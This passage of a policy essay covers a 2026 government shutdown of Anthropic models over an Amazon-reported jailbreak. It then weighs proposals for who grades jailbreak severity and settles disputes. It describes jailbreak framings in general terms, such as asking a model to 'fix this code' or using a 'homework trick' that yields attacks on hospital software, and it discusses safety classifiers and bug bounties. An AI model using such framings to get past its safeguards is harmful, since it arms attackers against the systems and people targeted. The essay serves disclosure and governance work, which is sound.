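Capability gain determines the result. In June Anthropic repeatedly called the jailbreak narrow, but a narrow jailbreak scores only three points lower. Accepting its other argument, that weaker models could do the same, reduces the rating to zero. Secrecy wouldn't have reduced the officials' score much either. If the scorer gave discoverability a 0 because Amazon had reported the technique privately, the total would still be 11.

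Officials would have had some reason to distrust this result. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and the rule that ends the scoring at zero matches the argument the company had just made in its own defence. But Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is helping to draft the scale.

The scale also doesn't specify whether to score what the researchers obtained, which Anthropic's comparisons cover, or what others could obtain with the same technique, which worried Sacks. The Firefox test could have helped settle this if testers had given Fable 5 the vulnerable browser code, asked it to "fix this code", and tried to build attacks from the output. A success rate about as low as Opus 4.8's would have made Anthropic's zero look sound, while one anywhere near Mythos 5's 88.4% would have supported the officials. Neither side's public account describes such a test.

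### How the models returned

Talks began the day after the shutdown. Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke for the government, and Anthropic sent its co-founder Tom Brown and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz. Anthropic's technical staff also travelled to Washington.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Bove reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the main worry was who could get access, because the government could vet the organisations on a list but not the general public.

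Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirements. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that this followed a review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

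By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworded version. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging.

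Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The fix did make it worse for defenders. Whether the fix is meaningful depends on who was right about severity. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is correct, the fix barely reduces what an attacker can learn. It reduces the danger only if Fable 5 could have done more with the technique than Opus 4.8 can.

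Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had found inadequate. The two judgements are compatible, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it doesn't include a rating of Amazon's jailbreak.

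Anthropic made four commitments to the government when Fable 5 came back:

- Give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
- Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- Set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
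- Work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The second commitment would have helped most in June, when Amazon's report reached the White House before Anthropic and the government had an agreed way to assess it. None of the four commitments specifies how severe a jailbreak must be before Anthropic withdraws a model, or who makes the decision if the two sides disagree again.

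### Who had the last word

The government showed that it can take a leading American model offline within hours, without publishing a severity rating or waiting for a court. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June order. An administration official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime", although the June order disclaims mandatory licensing.

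A shutdown like this works only if the developer still hosts the model. The legal limits of this power are unclear because the government lifted the controls without establishing that access to a model counts as an export.

The standard for a shutdown is also unclear. Developers know that a jailbreak can lead to one, but they don't know whether the deciding factor in June was the danger of the technique, the capability of the underlying model or Anthropic's response. Anthropic's response seems to have mattered a good deal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is right, a more cooperative developer with the same flaw could have kept its model online.

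Earlier disputes between the administration and Anthropic make the reasons for the order harder to separate. A couple of weeks before, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order.

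In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". S&P Global reports that at the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

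## Proposals for who should grade flaws and settle disagreements

When an outside researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer usually grades it, and a researcher who thinks the grade is too low has nobody to appeal to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers also have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and confirming a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Grading criteria also differ between companies, so a finding that gets one developer's top rating might barely interest another.

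### How developers handle outside reports

The bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for weapons-related jailbreaks come with strict terms. By August 2026 Anthropic had also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, with much looser ones:

| | The two weapons bounties | Anthropic's cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Researchers the company accepts | Anyone |
| Confidentiality agreement | Required | None |
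| Publishing the finding | Only with the company's consent | Allowed, once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | No |

The bounties' confidentiality terms have no end date. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and OpenAI's cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. If one technique breaks both companies' models, a researcher who has reported it to one company may not be free to warn the other.

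Bounty participants can't see the grading rubric either. When OpenAI ran a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One, who was interested in the subject, called signing a confidentiality agreement "a lot to ask". Forum comments don't measure how many capable researchers stay away, but those who do have no other safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, because posting it publicly would let attackers use it.

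Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic made its cyber programme more open because of pressure after the export controls, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. Safety may also be a reason for treating biology differently. Secrecy does more good in biology because instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. That would justify hiding the model's answers, but not the grading criteria.

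The homework trick, which yields an attack on hospital booking software in 3 of 20 attempts, can illustrate what each proposal would change. Suppose a researcher with no contract finds it in a model that is already public. The researcher considers it severe, but the developer rates it low.

### A published rubric and an expert appeal

The quickest change that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose is for each developer to publish its rubric in enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a finding counts as high severity. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with a grade could take it to an independent expert, who would apply the same rubric. The developer could override the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would include the override in published statistics.

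For the homework trick, the outcome would depend on how the rubric treats repeated attempts. If the rating is based on an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries, which is about 80%, the expert would probably raise it. If it is based on a single try, which succeeds 15% of the time, the expert might have to confirm the low rating. An appeal can correct a developer's misapplication of its criteria, but it can't fix bad criteria. Outsiders could at least criticise the criteria once they could read them.

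Attackers could use a detailed public rubric to learn which answers are worth pursuing. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria and withholding the dangerous examples. Microsoft already publishes severity ratings for several kinds of AI flaw, and Anthropic has published the axes of its cyber scale.

The override statistics would embarrass a company that overrode nine of twelve experts, but they are a weaker safeguard than they look. A company that overrode only one expert would look reasonable, even if that case was the year's only severe jailbreak.

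Independent experts may also be hard to find. Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release and for the EU AI Office afterwards. He also sits on METR's board and on the EU's scientific panel. None of this is improper, but few people have the skills to judge an appeal, and many of them will have similar ties. An appeals process would need rules about who must recuse themselves.

### An independent clearinghouse

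In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate organisation to handle reports about every developer's models. It would work in four steps:

1. Accept reports all year round, after checking who the submitters are.
2. Grade each report on a standard rubric, with outside specialists checking any dangerous answers.
3. Notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before anyone publishes it.
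4. Help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from the developers' contributions, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them.

The clearinghouse would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software repairs since 1988. The developer's low rating of the homework trick would no longer determine who heard about it. Other developers could check their own models for the flaw, and the public would eventually learn of it. The developer could still refuse to fix it, because the clearinghouse could apply pressure mainly by publishing the flaw.

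FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws, is a first step. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* and estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form and 53 on MITRE's form for AI incidents. FLARE-AI requires 6 fields and offers up to 30.

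The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities instead of taking the report, because submitting the material may be illegal, even as evidence. Otherwise it asks only the further questions that apply, suggests recipients, and produces a report that the recipients' software can read.

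At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It could send reports to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can issue CVE identifiers or publish a vulnerability note. A note may be more useful for jailbreaks, many of which wouldn't qualify for an identifier. In 2019 CERT/CC published a note about a way to get malware past Cylance's AI-based detector, a flaw that never received a CVE.

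This lets a report of the homework trick reach several companies, but it doesn't provide an independent severity rating. A single report also doesn't reach everybody yet. CISA has moved its own cases to a separate platform, VINCE-NT, and the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* tells people to send reports meant for CISA there after November 17, 2026. The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, discloses its findings through VINCE, but it handles vulnerabilities in software, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

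A central collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. A clearinghouse would have to, at least long enough to grade the jailbreaks. Developers already hold their own collections, but a clearinghouse would hold jailbreaks for every company's models, so it would need security at least as good as theirs.

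It might also have too much work. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) said that rising numbers of software reports were straining the people who check and prioritise them, and NIST no longer tries to score every vulnerability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have developers pay for the bounties, but somebody would also have to pay for the grading. Grading only the reports that a researcher and a developer disagree about would save money.

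### A panel for disputed flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a panel that hears only disputes. They expect researchers and developers to resolve the vast majority of reports between themselves. The process starts with a model card, a document in which the developer sets out what the model is for and which problems it doesn't intend to fix. A researcher then submits examples of behaviour that violates the card:

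1. The developer checks that the examples support the report.
2. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates the model's stated purpose.
3. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the researcher can appeal to the panel.

The panel can ask for the developer's data without having to show it to the researcher. If the data doesn't refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw and the developer has to start work on it.

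Suppose the developer claims in the model card that the model will refuse at least 90% of requests for working attacks. The researcher's 3 successes in 20 attempts seem to contradict that claim. The developer replies that the sample is too small and the true success rate is 5%. The developer could be right, because a trick that works 5% of the time would still succeed three or more times in about 8% of 20-attempt tests. The panel asks for the developer's records, which show 100 successes in 2,000 attempts, and upholds the rejection. Yet somebody who tried the trick 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The panel is right that the model meets the standard in its card, but that standard is too weak to rule out a dangerous model.

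Because developers write the cards, they could exclude most flaws from what counts as reportable. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a card stating that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. They partly address this with a "common use" clause, which makes problems with a use reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never listed it. The panel then assesses how severe and widespread the harm is, and can recommend accepting the flaw, suggest changes to the card, advise on temporary protections or decide that the public should know. However, the clause needs a threshold for "common", and often only the developer knows how many people use its model for each purpose.

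The panel considers severity only in these unlisted cases. If the developer accepts that the homework trick is a flaw but calls it minor, the researcher has no clear ground for appeal. The panel's role could naturally extend to disputes about severity, but it would then need a shared severity scale as well as the model card.

The proposal included plans for a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference with real reports and independent adjudicators, and Zhu and colleagues report that hundreds of red-teamers took part in testing these ideas there. A conference is an easier setting than a product launch, because a developer may accept a ruling in an exercise but resist one that would delay its sales.

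Researchers also have to feel safe reporting a flaw. Testing for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use. In 2025 Longpre and others from 24 organisations proposed a standard template for flaw reports and wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers. The developer would still rate the homework trick, but the researcher could challenge the rating with less fear of losing an account or being sued. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, developers could limit the protection to people who report promptly and don't use what they find to harm anyone.

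### A standard run by the industry

The Frontier Model Forum could get the largest developers to use one scale, the jailbreak rating system that Ferreira describes. It has also arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about jailbreaks.

Together, these could put some pressure on a developer that rates the homework trick low. It would share the trick with the other members, who would try it on their own models and score it using the same method. If two of them rated it high, the developer would have to explain why its model was different. But the researcher might never see those scores, and a company that challenged a rival's rating could expect the rival to challenge its ratings in turn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel.

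The companies would be writing the rules for judging themselves, an objection that also applies to Anthropic's scale, but they could start without waiting for legislation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the companies begin, but want standards bodies to turn the result into a single standard that no vendor controls. FIRST plays that role for CVSS, so a vendor can score its own flaw but can't rewrite the scale to get a lower score.

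### A government hazard scale with resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes that government bodies, instead of companies, set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The work would fall to NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The precedents are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

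A team of federal examiners would work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to its facilities and models, and would check the safeguards while the company was still building them. Their remit would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

The scale would rate the hazard of a model, not the severity of each jailbreak. An examiner who received a report of the homework trick would ask whether the safeguards still met the requirements for that model's level. This could be more useful than asking whether the trick was "high" or "low", because it leads directly to what the developer has to do. But the paper describes no appeal process for a company that disagrees with an examiner, and it doesn't explicitly give examiners the power to stop a release.

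Its comparison with military contractors shows why that matters. The Pentagon stations staff in factories to oversee the weapons it buys, and it can refuse to accept a weapon if they find a serious fault. Most users of a public chatbot are not government customers, so a federal examiner would need some other power.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments by independent evaluators, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. Federal examiners could use similar rules. For example, if an examiner and a developer still disagreed about the homework trick after five days, both could present their evidence to a named official.

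The paper anticipates the objection that the government isn't capable of this, and replies that the country has managed nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens and needs only the courage to do it again. Courage alone would not be enough, because those systems rest on decades of experience with physical hazards, whereas AI testers still disagree about how to measure a jailbreak, and the baseline changes with each new model. Six months is probably enough to publish a first version of the scale, but not to establish that its levels are right, so the agencies would have to revise it often.

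### A legal power to block a release

Other proposals would give the government a specific legal power to stop a model, instead of using export controls as it did in June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, allow unsafe models to be blocked, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

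TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft bill, obtained by Politico, that would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

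Under a threshold like Anthropic's, the commerce secretary would have to estimate what attackers could do with the homework trick. An attack that cost 300 hospitals $2 million each would do $600 million of damage, so the model would stay on sale unless the attack also threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The threshold would prevent a shutdown over a trivial jailbreak, and it would have protected Anthropic in June if the company's account of Amazon's findings was right.

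A threshold for harm wouldn't have settled that dispute, though, because the two sides disagreed about what the bypass gave attackers, so each could have claimed to be right under the threshold. A law would also need published technical criteria that specify which tests to run, how many attempts to allow and which other models to include in the baseline. Such criteria would have required somebody to run the tests before the government ordered the shutdown, or soon afterwards if the danger seemed too urgent to wait.

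Fixed criteria could go out of date quickly, and developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Congress could leave the details to an agency that revises them on a public timetable and keeps the exact test questions secret. Giving one department the power to decide which companies can sell their products is a harder problem, especially after the Commerce Department acted through a private letter in June. Published criteria would help because a court could check whether officials had followed them.

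Testing models is less contentious than blocking their release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government tests of the most advanced models before release. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also sees a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A compulsory test would produce evidence about the homework trick, but the law would still have to specify who decides how to act on it.

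People also disagree about whether a federal law should replace the states' laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that it should, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Some safety and consumer groups want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. A single set of definitions would simplify disputes about severity, but the states' reporting duties can coexist with a federal power to block.

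### Speed, secrecy and liability

Some proposals would produce a rating faster than others. A developer can grade a jailbreak the day it arrives, while a panel has to gather evidence and hear both sides. The delay is a serious drawback only if the repair has to wait for the rating. If the model is already public, the developer could block the homework trick as soon as its staff had reproduced it and argue about severity afterwards. The temporary block might make the model refuse some real homework, but that is usually tolerable for a few weeks. Before a launch, waiting for an independent rating may delay the release, but nobody outside the company is exposed to the flaw yet, so independence should usually take priority over speed.

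How long to keep a flaw secret is harder to settle. Software researchers traditionally wait a few months before publishing a vulnerability so the vendor has time to fix it. Developers can argue that jailbreaks need longer, because a fix often stops only one technique and a published description may help attackers find a variation. But long secrecy also has risks. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others may publish out of frustration, as an independent researcher recently did with six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

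Barton-Cooper and Gleave sensibly suggest that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers straight away. The public could then learn that a developer had rated the homework trick low, and why, without learning how to write the prompt.

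The least developed question is who should be liable for a wrong rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company may therefore be legally safer if it never acknowledges a report. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill from the start.

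If an independent clearinghouse rated the homework trick low and attackers then used it on a hospital, the developer would cite that rating in its defence, and the hospital might sue the clearinghouse. A grader that had to pay for every underestimate would soon rate everything high, making its ratings useless for deciding what to fix first.

For military and intelligence AI, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems' safety. Lawmakers could apply the same standard to commercial models and to independent graders. It would penalize a developer that hid the result of testing the homework trick, but not someone who tested it properly and honestly underrated it. A developer that left a researcher's report unread as a precaution would also be taking a legal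 risk.
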